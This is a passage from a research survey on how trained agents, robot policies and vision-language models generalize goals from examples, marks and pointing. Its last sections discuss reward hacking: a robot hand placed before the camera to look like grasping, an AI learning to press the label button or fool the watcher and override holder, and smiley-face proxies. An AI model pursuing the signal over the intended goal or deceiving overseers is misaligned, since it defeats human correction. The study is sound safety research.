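6. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error. One set of 57 such numbers serves all 298 agents.

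The first part of J rewards success. The second part is largest when p is one half, which stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The slope of J with respect to p is 1 + τ log((1 − p)/p). Since (1 − p)/p equals e^−v, this simplifies to 1 − τv, so the value stops rising when v = 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, so v is about 1.43 and the success rate is 81%.

The fitted table shows how training on one object affects the value of others. If every value starts at zero and training on an object φ runs until the value stops rising, another object φ′ ends up with the value

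v(φ′) = (1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

The matrix SSᵀ acts as a measure of similarity. Using Brown and Young's fitted numbers, the formula gives these values:

| Trained on | Same shape, new colour | Same colour, new shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross: 0.90 | Red ring: 0.35 |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond: 0.60 | Red ring: 0.68 |

The model thus reproduces the difference between the two agents, with shape mattering more after the cross and colour slightly more after the diamond.

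It also accounts for persistence and blocking. Training on a blue diamond raises its value to 1.43, and later training on a red cross lowers it only to about 1.30. The second stage has no blue diamonds, so the agent loses nothing by continuing to value them. In the blocking case, training on a red diamond already gives a red cross a value of 0.60, so later training on the cross adds only 0.83 instead of 1.43.

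The model correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 87.7% of cases that weren't near-ties, or 79.0% when Brown and Young ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither. These predictions use the agent's training history, while the 89.7% figure relied on a separate set of scores for each agent. Both percentages come from the data used to fit the model, but its average error was almost the same on held-out training histories (0.153) as on that data (0.151). A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two stages much better than chance.

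A version that considered only the last stage of training got 77.3% right, so the earlier training clearly matters. However, a version that treated both stages as simultaneous got 87.1%. The order of training can change an agent's preferences a good deal when two goals share a feature, but accounting for it made little difference to overall accuracy.

### Why the two maze studies differ

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents' preferences depended on an arbitrary choice of colour channel, while Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Different test objects may explain part of the difference. Yellow uses both the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow goal by either one, and testing it with red and green lines shows which it uses. Brown and Young's coloured objects each used only one channel.

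The background may also matter. On a black background, a red object and a blue one share no colour channel. Brown and Young used black objects, so their floor was presumably lighter. If it was white, a red cross and a blue cross would both look like dark crosses in the green channel. An agent that used this channel would seem to follow shape, but its preference would again depend on how the image stores colour. Repeating their tests on a black floor could settle this.

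The particular shapes probably matter too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used only a line and a gem, and in Brown and Young's study the balance between shape and colour differed between crosses and diamonds. The networks also had different designs. Brown and Young attribute their shape results to the kind of image-processing network they used, and earlier research had found that such networks often classify pictures by shape.

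Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that the large number of training histories serves a similar purpose to using more seeds, which is reasonable for averages. The argument is less convincing for single agents, such as the one trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross, since another seed might have produced a different result.

### Robots that follow the camera, the scene or the old place

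The same problem affects much larger systems. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models. These start from a model trained on images and text, and learn to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Naming the target in words instead of marking it still leaves the goal ambiguous.

Trained agents often choose a task by camera position instead of the instruction. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a policy called π0 on two sets of real recordings, each with its own camera position, target object and instruction. When they gave the robot the instruction from one set and the camera view from the other, it often did the task that matched the view, and it succeeded at the instructed one in only 20% of trials.

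They trace the problem to the way researchers assemble large robot datasets. Laboratories tend to record a few tasks from a few camera positions, so the view reveals which laboratory made a recording and therefore which tasks are likely. For two collections with no tasks or views in common, the strength of this link on a scale from 0 to 1 is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of tasks and views within each collection, measured in bits. With one task and one view in each, C is 0 and the view identifies the task perfectly. With four equally common tasks and four equally common views in each, C is 8 and the link falls to one third. More variety within the collections weakens the link, but it can't remove it as long as they have nothing in common.

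Xing and colleagues then added recordings of a third object from both camera positions. The robot stopped following the camera view, and its success rate rose to 75%. Like the few levels with a moved coin, the new recordings made the accidental feature less reliable. But variety alone isn't enough. In a simulation, success on new combinations fell to zero when each of ten tasks had its own camera position, because every position still identified a task.

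Other features of a scene can have the same effect. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives the example of a background texture that always accompanies an object. A policy may rely on the texture if it is easier to learn, even if the object's shape and position better predict the right movement.

Sometimes a policy relies almost entirely on the scene instead of the instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested policies on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. Without instructions, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT completed 69.1% of the tasks it had trained on, and π0.5, a successor to π0, completed 51.7%. Both completed only about 10% in the group of tasks that all share one scene, where they couldn't work out the task from the scene alone. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without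 instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials on another set of tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

Fang and colleagues also gave the policies new instructions in familiar scenes. On average, π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and the object from the scene's original task in 65.6%. In one group of tasks, removing the original object raised three policies' average rate of touching the requested object from 39.0% to 64.4%.

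Policies can fail the same test for different reasons. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test with a red and a blue object, one above the other. The policies had learned to respond to colour and position words, but the test combined the words and layouts in new ways. The table shows how often each policy went for the right object, where guessing would score 50%.

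| Policy | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T-N1.6's 5% is far below chance, apparently because the policy had learned "red" as an instruction to move down. The red object had been at the bottom in training. Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction was. The red object was on top in its test, so its 95% for "red" doesn't show that it understood colour.

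When a red block replaced a red apple in the same place, the policies often grasped the block, although π0.5 correctly left it alone in 85% of trials. On a real robot, π0.5 trained on 100 demonstrations reached for memorized positions when someone moved the target to a new place.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six policies for this tendency to reach for old locations. They first swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. Five policies almost always closed the gripper where the requested object used to be, and π0.5 usually did, though it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. In a second test, they left the scene unchanged but requested a different object. Three policies went to the target of the scene's original task. The other three, including π0.5, mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training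 scenes. So some policies had associated a location with the scene, and others with the object's name.

In π0.5, information about the object's new position was present all along. Zhang and colleagues measured attention, which indicates how strongly one part of a network's input draws on another. The object's name drew on the part of the picture that showed the moved object at 6.4 times the average rate. They then blocked two routes by which the instruction could influence the arm, using a stricter count under which the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials:

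- Blocking the route through the camera image reduced this to 0.
- Blocking the direct route from the instruction to the movements raised it to 64.

With the objects in their original places, the policy reached the target in 199 of 200 trials even without the direct route. Both routes normally lead to the same place, so ordinary tests don't show that they can lead to different ones.

### Similarity and natural kinds

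On the second view, a learner extends an example to whatever it finds most similar. The robot experiments support this in one respect, because learners with the same training data don't all generalize alike. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several policies on two tasks, each with its own camera view. A small policy called SmolVLA didn't follow the camera view at all. When the researchers replaced the vision-language model inside it, the new versions generally did worse. One replacement had the best average scores on general tests, yet the resulting policy often followed the camera view.

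This study also helps with the objection that explaining behaviour by similarity is circular. Gerigk and colleagues measured similarity inside the network, without letting the robot move. They gave it an instruction from one task and a camera view from the other, and recorded its internal state h just before it would act. They then compared h with its usual state for the instructed task, c_task, and its usual state for the task that went with the view, c_cue:

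m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

A positive m means the network's state is closer to the one for the wrong task. Across 21 combinations of policy and camera arrangement, m was closely related to how often the robot did the wrong task. Brown and Young's SSᵀ is weaker evidence on this point because they derived it from the agents' choices, although it also predicts choices after training histories they held out.

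But the experiments suggest that a learner may not have a single, fixed sense of similarity. Two agents with the same design and training procedure can differ because of a random seed, and a single agent's preferences depend on what it learned first. Parts of one system can also differ, as the actor and critic did about the wall. In π0.5, one route leads to the object and another to its old place. The earlier comparison between a person and a network gave each a fixed set of penalties for differences in shape, colour and place. For a real network, engineers would have to measure the penalties again after each round of training, and might find that the "colour" penalty tracks something other than colour.

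The third view holds that some targets are better candidates than others, however the learner interprets them. By Lewis's standard, a coin is a much better candidate than the right-hand end of a level, but the agents learned to go to the end. Lewis was explaining what words refer to, not what networks learn, so this result doesn't refute him. His theory still allows a designer to say that the agents learned the wrong target, but it gives little help in predicting what they will pursue.

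The results raise more of a difficulty for Miller's proposal, on which a name attaches to the kind that gives a speaker the ability to recognize that kind. The yellow line gave some agents the ability to find things bright in the green channel and others the ability to find things bright in the red channel. If Miller's condition applied to these agents, the same training object would stand for different kinds depending on the random seed.

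The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that different learners will arrive at the same concepts. The agents in the small mazes didn't, but this is a weak test of the hypothesis. They never had to predict or handle anything, so one colour channel contained all the information they needed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their mazes may be too simple for meaningful generalization.

π0.5 is a better test, because it began as a model trained on a wide range of images and text. It does seem to have kept a usable connection between an object's name and the object, which is roughly what the hypothesis would predict. Yet the arm usually went to the old place, much like the imagined robot whose language model knew which mug its owner wanted. Shared concepts alone don't settle what a robot pursues.

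## Whether vision-language models read marks as people do

A vision-language model like the one inside π0.5 can answer questions about pictures and help steer a robot arm. People sometimes share pictures with circles and arrows on them, often with a caption that explains what the mark is for. If a mark works through a practice of using it, as the first view holds, a model could learn the practice from such examples. It could also learn what people usually want when they circle something, which would help it in the way the fourth view describes.

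### How a drawn circle reaches the model

The model receives a marked image only as pixels. Software cuts the picture into small squares called patches, and a network turns each patch into a list of numbers. In the Molmo2 family of models, a patch is 14 pixels across (Clark, Yang and colleagues, *MolmoPoint*, 2026). The software pools four patches into one image token, which covers 28 by 28 pixels. A language model then processes the image tokens together with the words of the question.

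A vision-language model receives no separate input identifying the pixels that someone added, so a red circle drawn on the photograph arrives in the same form as a red hoop lying on the table. A picture 784 pixels square becomes 784 image tokens, and a circle 112 pixels across passes through about 16 of them. The model must have learned to treat those tokens as a comment on the scene and not as part of it. The robot arms that received a mask as an extra layer of the image didn't have this problem.

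### The red circle

Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023), in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, showed that a model can learn this even if nobody sets out to teach it. CLIP, an earlier vision-language model, only gives a score s(i, t) for how well an image i matches a text t. To find a dog's right ear with it, the researchers did the following:

1. They drew a red circle at one possible location, a, which gave a marked image iₐ.
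2. CLIP scored this image against the text t, "an image of the right ear of a dog".
3. They repeated this for the other locations and chose the one with the highest score, argmaxₐ s(iₐ, t).

On photographs of birds, this method matched the names of body parts to the right locations 58.2% of the time. Cropping the picture around each location scored 25.5%, and random guessing scored 8.2%. Cropping may have done worse because it removes the rest of the bird.

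The researchers think CLIP learned about circles from its training data. They searched six million images from a collection that formed part of that data, using a classifier to select the 10,000 most likely to contain marks. They inspected these and found marks in 70, or about 0.001% of the six million. The images they didn't inspect may have contained more, but marks were clearly rare. Larger models made better use of the marks. The smallest original CLIP model in the comparison scored 19.1% on the birds.

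The style of the mark also affected the results. Averaged over sizes and colours, circles scored 33.5%, arrows 28.3%, squares 24.1% and crosses 21.5%. Red circles averaged 36.4% and yellow ones 32.4%. Shtedritski and colleagues attribute red's advantage to people's habit of marking with it, since a rarer colour such as purple should have stood out more. This is weak evidence, because the differences between colours were no larger than those between sizes.

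CLIP had also learned an undesirable association between red circles and criminality. The researchers used it to sort pictures of people into a positive category ("honest person"), a neutral one ("person") and a criminal one ("criminal", "thief" or "suspicious person"). On 1,352 photographs, adding a red circle raised the criminal share from 29.8% to 47.9% and reduced the positive share from 22.7% to 1.6%. On 1,000 computer-generated faces, it raised the criminal share from 63.9% to 80.9%. All five versions of CLIP showed this effect on the photographs, and four did on the generated faces.

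Shtedritski and colleagues think the cause is probably news pictures with a circle around a suspect or a missing person. People have seen such pictures too, but they consider who drew a circle and why, so they don't suspect a friend of a crime just because someone circled her in a holiday photograph. CLIP had learned which words tend to accompany circles, but its score didn't depend on why someone had drawn this one.

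Later in 2023, a method called Set-of-Mark used numbers instead. Software divides a picture into regions and prints a number on each, so a model can answer, for example, "region 3". This makes the answer easy to interpret, but the model still has to connect each number with the right region.

### A blue marker instead of a red one

A person asked about two marked points would normally give the same answer whether the markers were red or blue. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested whether nine vision-language models do the same. In one task, the model had to judge which of two marked points in a picture was closer to the camera. In the other, it had to choose the point in a second picture that corresponded to a marked point in the first, such as the same part of another animal. The standard marker was a small red circle with a label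 above it. The researchers also tried 16 other styles, varying the colour, shape, size and label.

Accuracy on the same pictures and questions changed by up to 21% when the marker style changed. Llama 4 Scout was better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at judging depth with red markers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first among all nine models with blue ones. No style was best for every model, though the marker's size and the position of its label usually affected accuracy more than its colour or shape.

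Changes in ranking can exaggerate the effect of marker style. In a depth test with only about a hundred pictures, InternVL3-8B ranked fourth with the standard markers, at 76.5% accuracy. With square markers it fell to eighth, and its accuracy dropped substantially, to 63.5%. With larger lettering it rose to third, but its accuracy increased only to 77.6%, or about one more correct answer.

Feng and colleagues' larger tests are better evidence. They compared each style with the standard one on the same pictures, then repeated the comparison on many random resamples of those pictures to see whether the difference could be due to chance. For every model, at least one style made a statistically significant difference. The changes in judging depth were typically smaller than in the small test.

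A wrong answer in these tests doesn't show that a model misunderstood the marker, because the model may have found the right points and misjudged their depth. But when only the marker changes, the marker must be responsible for any consistent change in accuracy. One possible reason is that the software divides the picture into tokens, so a marker 10 pixels wide may fall within one token or be split between four. A large marker can also hide part of what it marks. Compressing the image file, which people hardly notice, also changed the rankings in the small depth test, but had little effect on a more conventional test of questions about pictures.

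People treat a marker's colour as incidental unless somebody gives it a meaning. The models seem to have learned how people mark images along with some incidental features of the marks, much as the game agents learned the coin's usual position. A robot's owner who used a blue pen instead of a red one might get a different result without meaning anything different.

### When the mark is not the target

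People also use marks as landmarks. If the owner circles the plate and asks for whatever is nearest to it, she wants the mug. A benchmark called Point-Bench, which *PointArena* (2025) introduced, has a category for requests of this kind. One example is "Point to the item closest to the marked point." The model answers with a point of its own, which counts as correct if it falls inside the right region. The benchmark has 982 queries in five categories, and Clark and colleagues report these scores:

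| | Parts with a function | Reasoning about the scene | Relative to a marked point | All five categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.3 | 87.8 | 86.3 | 89.1 |
| MolmoPoint-8B | 85.9 | 77.2 | 39.0 | 70.7 |
| Molmo2-8B | 84.8 | 71.5 | 44.5 | 68.7 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 69.7 | 60.1 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7 | 71.0 | 41.0 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 81.3 | 60.6 | 23.5 | 58.5 |

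MolmoPoint's results suggest that a model can be good at pointing without being good at using someone else's point. It scores within seven points of people when the query asks for a functional part, such as the handle used for pouring, but 47 points below them when the query depends on a mark. It differs from Molmo2-8B mainly in how it produces a point. Instead of writing out coordinates, it selects an image token, then one of the four patches within it, then one of nine positions within the patch. This improved the overall score by two points, but the score on queries that depend on a mark fell by about 11 queries out of 200, which could be chance.

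The scores make the task look harder than it would be in ordinary use, because the benchmark includes only queries that no more than one of three models answered correctly. The same filter was used in every category, so it doesn't readily explain why most models did so much worse on marked points than on functional parts.

The table is also out of date for Google's robotics model, which did best on marked points. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in April that version 1.6 outperformed version 1.5 on all four tasks in its comparison. In its *Gemini Robotics ER* documentation, Google now recommends a newer model, ER 2, and lists pointing among the model's capabilities. So the best current score is probably higher than 67.5.

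A model can also fail these queries by simply returning the marked point as its answer. Su, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PointRL*, guard against this shortcut in training. Of their 1,647 training examples, 398 pair a cue with a target, and the reward penalizes a model for copying a cue when the instruction asks for something else. The reward otherwise depends on d, the distance from the model's point to the target region:

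score = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

A point anywhere on the target has d = 0 and scores 1, so the model isn't penalized for choosing the mug's rim instead of its base. The constant σ controls how quickly the score falls with distance from the target. This training raised the overall Point-Bench score of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 56.1% to 65.6%.

### Following a finger

*Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow a pointing finger in pictures taken from the viewpoint of someone wearing smart glasses. Eight volunteers wore such glasses in shops, zoos, streets and homes, pointed at things that interested them and named each one aloud, so the researchers knew the right answer. This produced 1,162 question-and-answer pairs, and a simulator produced another 10,567. The software discarded a simulated picture if something blocked the line from the fingertip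 to the target.

People scored 95.9% on a sample of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.3% and GPT-5.2 Instant 59.3%, while random guessing scored about 30% on the questions with fixed answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.0% on the real pictures alone.

Li and colleagues examined 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. In most of them, the model either chose something next to the finger in the picture instead of following the finger's direction, or ignored the gesture and chose something conspicuous. In one picture, a person points to a white jacket, but the fingertip appears closer to a brown one, and both models answered about the brown jacket. Like Wittgenstein's pupil who looks from fingertip to wrist, they responded to the gesture by a different rule. Their rule still gives the right answer whenever the target is near the fingertip.

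In *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?*, Choi, Miles and colleagues (2026) found similar failures with video. When someone pointed to two black pots, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-32B both answered that the pots were different colours. To address this, the researchers calculated the hand's position in three dimensions and gave it to the model as extra input, so that the model didn't have to work out the geometry from pixels alone.

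Li and colleagues instead trained models on the simulated pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B, which had scored 58.2% overall, improved to 77.8% and overtook Gemini 3 Pro. The size of the remaining gap depends on the pictures:

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Before | After | People | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pictures | 58.3 | 81.4 | 95.8 | 62% |
| Real pictures | 58.1 | 72.0 | 96.0 | 37% |

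These results support the first view's claim that pointing depends on training in a particular practice. General exposure to images and text took the models about halfway from guessing to human performance, and training on a few thousand examples of pointing took a fairly small model considerably further. The choice of examples also matters a great deal, since what the model learned transferred only in part to real people, who hold their arms in more ways than the simulator showed.

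### Right answers from unintended rules

A model that always chooses what is nearest the fingertip will get some answers right, so researchers need to look at more than the answers to find out how often correct ones come from unintended rules. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles designed to be easy for people. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked models to state their rule as well as produce the new grid, then judged whether the stated rule was the intended one.

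In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. Its rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fit all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. The digits were arbitrary codes for the colours, like the colour channels that misled the small maze agents. In another puzzle, where the intended answer was the colour in the middle, Claude Sonnet 4 used a rule about how often each digit occurred and got the right answer anyway.

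The table shows results for models that could also write and run computer code.

| Model | Correct grids, from text | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, from pictures | Intended rule stated, from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

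People, who saw the puzzles as pictures, produced 73% of the grids correctly, and about 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The comparison with the models is inexact because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers. People might also have found patterns in the digits if they had seen the puzzles in that form. The models' stated rules seem to be a fair guide to what they did, because the grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

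When given pictures, the models often gave the right rule but failed to apply it, partly because they got the grid's size wrong. Scoring only their grids would therefore underestimate their understanding.

Newer models are much better than these three at puzzles of this kind. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent evidence from 1,600 newly generated puzzles with ten test grids each. A rule that relies on an accident of the examples should fail on at least some of the ten. The puzzles were presented as text, and the models tested all had publicly available weights, so the results don't cover the strongest systems. The best model solved 63.5% of test grids on average, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

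If a model either applied the right rule perfectly or failed completely, it would solve all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles. If it had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten in about 1%. The actual figure lies between these, so the models seem to have had a reliable rule for some puzzles and an unreliable method for others. Some failures may be mistakes in applying a correct rule.

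Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations of the puzzles clustered by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving something, more than by broader concepts such as inside and outside. In a request to fetch a circled mug, this would be like representing "fetch" more distinctly than the relation between the circle and what lies inside it. The puzzles were grids of digits, so the finding doesn't show whether models do the same with photographs.

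### What words add to a mark

Words can remove much of the ambiguity that a mark leaves. Suppose the robot's owner circles the red mug and adds, "Bring me a mug like this, but not a chipped one." The word "mug" rules out the tomato, the handle and the spot beside the plate. "A mug like this" refers to a kind of mug rather than that particular one. "Bring me" specifies the action, and "but not a chipped one" adds an exception. She could instead draw a cross on a chipped mug, but the robot would have to know what a cross means, and the cross wouldn't cover chipped mugs outside the picture. Her sentence still doesn't settle whether the blue mug is enough like the red one.

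Words can also describe a target by features that no outline shows. In *StAR*, Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026) divide such requests into four types: those that give a purpose, depend on background knowledge, compare things in the picture, or require several steps of reasoning. Even a carefully written description can fit more than its author intended. When the researchers checked an older set of test questions, they redrew the masks for 113 pictures and reworded three questions, because some masks were inaccurate and some questions could also apply to things outside the mask.

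A robot policy will use both the mark and the words only if its training rewards using both. To learn what a box and a verb each contribute, a policy needs examples in which the same box appears with different verbs, and the same verb with different boxes. Staley and colleagues' policy could succeed without using its text, because the text never changed. Mentioning the gesture in a question also doesn't always help a model answer it. On Li and colleagues' simulated pictures, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.0% when the question used a phrase such as "the object I am pointing at", and 59.5% when it used only a word such as "this".

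Another approach is to let the words determine the mark. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into the Scene*, use a vision-language model to work out which objects matter for a task, examining the scene in stages. Software then darkens and blurs everything else. Each pixel has a score s, which is 1 inside the boxes round the chosen objects and 0 elsewhere, and its brightness I becomes

I × (β + (1 − β)s)

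where β is a number between 0 and 1 that keeps the background from going completely black. If β is 0.3, a background pixel keeps 30% of its brightness, while a pixel on a chosen object doesn't change. Unlike a red circle, this doesn't depend much on a convention, because it makes the alternatives harder to see. It improved results by 10% to 15% in a simulated assembly task with decoy pieces on the table.

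Xiao and colleagues also trained a small add-on that does something similar for a robot policy without the slow reasoning. It improved the policy's success rate by up to 9.6% on a test with altered scenes. Hiding the alternatives is risky because, if the system chooses the wrong object, the policy can no longer see the right one clearly. The add-on therefore leaves the picture unaltered when it is too uncertain about which parts matter.

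## Whether the agent seeks the thing or its appearance

A robot could take a circle to mean the red mug, as its owner intended, and still have learned a goal about pictures of mugs. It could then achieve its goal by holding a printed photograph of a mug in front of the camera.

### Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes a similar problem with the labels that people give to examples. (Arbital is a website of reference articles, many of them on AI alignment.) Suppose that people want to teach an AI system to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of a webcam. One person places various objects there. Another, the watcher, presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry on the pedestal, and each press labels the scene as a positive example. Every label is the end of a chain of causes:

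1. A farm grows a strawberry.
2. Someone puts it on the pedestal.
3. The watcher sees it and judges that it is a strawberry.
4. She presses the button.

The teachers want the system to learn about the strawberry, but they can only indicate it through the watcher's judgement and her press of the button. The same labels also fit "things from strawberry farms", "things that make the watcher think of strawberries" and "anything that ends with a press of the button".

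The wrong candidates can even fit better than the right one. Arbital gives the example of a watcher who slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Suppose a training set has 1,000 scenes. In ten of them the watcher mistakes a plastic strawberry for a real one, and in two others her finger slips.

| Candidate goal | Labels it matches |
|---|---|
| There is a strawberry on the pedestal | 988 |
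| The watcher thinks there is a strawberry on the pedestal | 998 |
| Something presses the button | 1,000 |

A concept of a late link in the chain takes account of everything earlier that affects that link, including accidents that a concept of an early link misses. A system that adopts whichever concept best predicts the labels will therefore adopt the concept of the button, if it knows enough about buttons and watchers to form it. Early in training it may not know enough, so it could pursue strawberries for a while and change its goal as it learned more, even if the examples stayed the same.

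This argument assumes that only accuracy matters. A learner that also preferred simple concepts might dismiss the twelve mismatches as noise, since a model of the watcher's eyesight and fingers is far more complicated than a concept of a strawberry. Arbital considers building in such a preference, for example by preventing the system from using its model of the watcher when it defines the goal. But a very capable system might learn a concept of "strawberry" so detailed that it amounted to a description of what fools the watcher.

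### Why the system's own experiments can mislead it

A system unsure of its goal could run its own version of a cue-conflict test by creating a case in which the candidate goals imply different labels and waiting to see which label the case is given.

Suppose the agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that the labels mark strawberries and that they mark presses of the button. It presses the button while the pedestal is empty, and a positive label appears. This result has a probability of 1 under the button hypothesis, but only about 0.002 under the strawberry hypothesis, where it could happen only through a slip of the finger. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the button hypothesis rises to 1/(1 + 0.002), or about 0.998.

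The system has correctly learned what produces labels, but its teachers wanted strawberries. It would get a similar result by making a plastic strawberry that fooled the watcher. A third person with an override button could correct the label, but only until the system learned to fool that person or reach the button.

A robot in an assistance game would interpret the experiment differently, because it would treat a label as evidence of what the watcher wants. It would know that it had pressed the button itself and that the label would have appeared whatever she wanted, so it wouldn't change the probabilities it assigns to what she wants. The plastic strawberry is a harder case because the watcher really does press the button, so the robot also has to work out that she has made a mistake.

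### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on smiling faces

An early dispute about AI safety concerned the same question. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws like Isaac Asimov's laws for robots would be too ambiguous to make very intelligent machines safe. He proposed giving the machines suitable emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness penalized them. He warned against reducing happiness to a single number such as an average, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die.

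In a 2003 exchange on a public mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the risks of AI, objected that tiny manufactured mannequins would satisfy this goal, and that the machine would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people with them. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world that connected happiness with family, food, freedom and worthwhile work. A baby first values its mother's warmth and smiles, and comes to value her as it learns about her. Hibbard added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

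Hibbard was right that people often come to care about the source of a pleasant sensation. His examples don't show why a machine would do the same, since a better model of the world could equally help it find easier ways to produce smiles.

Yudkowsky later asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class, and whether a superintelligence with this goal would fill the galaxy with such pictures. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called these assumptions contradictory because they made the machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

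Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. Software can tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels, but the pixels don't determine which pictures should count as happy. Hibbard (2006) accepted the distinction in a June email. He argued that people generally agree about classifications, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. He had also given up the idea of hard-wiring the recognition of happiness, and now thought the machine should keep learning to recognize it.

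Yudkowsky set out his side more fully in *Magical Categories* (2008). A training set might contain smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats and boats as negative ones. A concept that includes molecule-sized smiley faces fits this set as well as one that excludes them. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into positive and negative. Which concept is right depends on what the person wants. Someone sorting artworks, for example, would count the Mona Lisa's painted smile as a smile.

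He added that even a perfect concept of a human smile wouldn't be enough, because the machine could force people's faces into permanent smiles. Rewarding it for human agreement would have a similar flaw, since it could manufacture things that resembled people saying yes but took few resources to make.

Counting concepts shows that the training set doesn't determine the goal, but it doesn't show that a learner is likely to choose the smiley faces. Goodman's argument about "grue" has the same limit. Hibbard's confidence that machines could learn human categories looks more reasonable now that models learn from vast amounts of human writing and pictures. But his answer about agreement replaces one label with another. A machine might know exactly what people mean by happiness and still have learned to pursue the signal of their agreement.

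### Robots that looked successful

Robots have since exploited both people's judgements and automatic scores. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example from its work with DeepMind. A person repeatedly watched two short clips of an agent and chose the one closer to the goal. An algorithm found a reward function that explained these choices, and the agent trained on it. A simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

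The people who chose these clips mistook movements that looked like grasping for real grasping. Those movements earned reward, so training made them more common. This did not require the robot to have any concept of deception.

In Shahriar and colleagues' robot arm experiment, the mistake came from the detection software. The arm had to learn to reach a red block, a baseball, an artificial pear or a pair of glasses, and its reward increased with the size of the target's mask in the camera image. When a detector called Detic drew the masks, the arm learned to reach the targets within 60,000 steps. When the detector was Grounding DINO, which often marked things that weren't the target, the arm pursued the false masks and never learned the task. Training lasted 100,000 steps, in episodes of at most 100 steps that ended early if the arm reached the target. The Detic run had 3,328 episodes. The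 Grounding DINO run had 1,000, the fewest possible, so apparently none ended early.

Grounding DINO worked well in another of their experiments, where the arm had trained in simulation with accurate masks. The detector only showed the arm where to go, and the arm nearly always reached its target. The arms, cameras and settings differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, an arm has an incentive to seek false detections if it earns reward from them, but not if it has already learned its task.

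Many researchers now use vision-language models to score a robot's attempts, which saves them from writing a reward for each task. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. The model gave five out of five to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it, but only two out of five to one that successfully opened a drawer.

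Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut using only a vision-language model's judgement of success. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often labelled the attempt a success while the robot was still picking up the nut.

They reduced such errors by having a second model rewrite the instruction until the first one judged a few demonstrations more accurately. They scored each version of the instruction by

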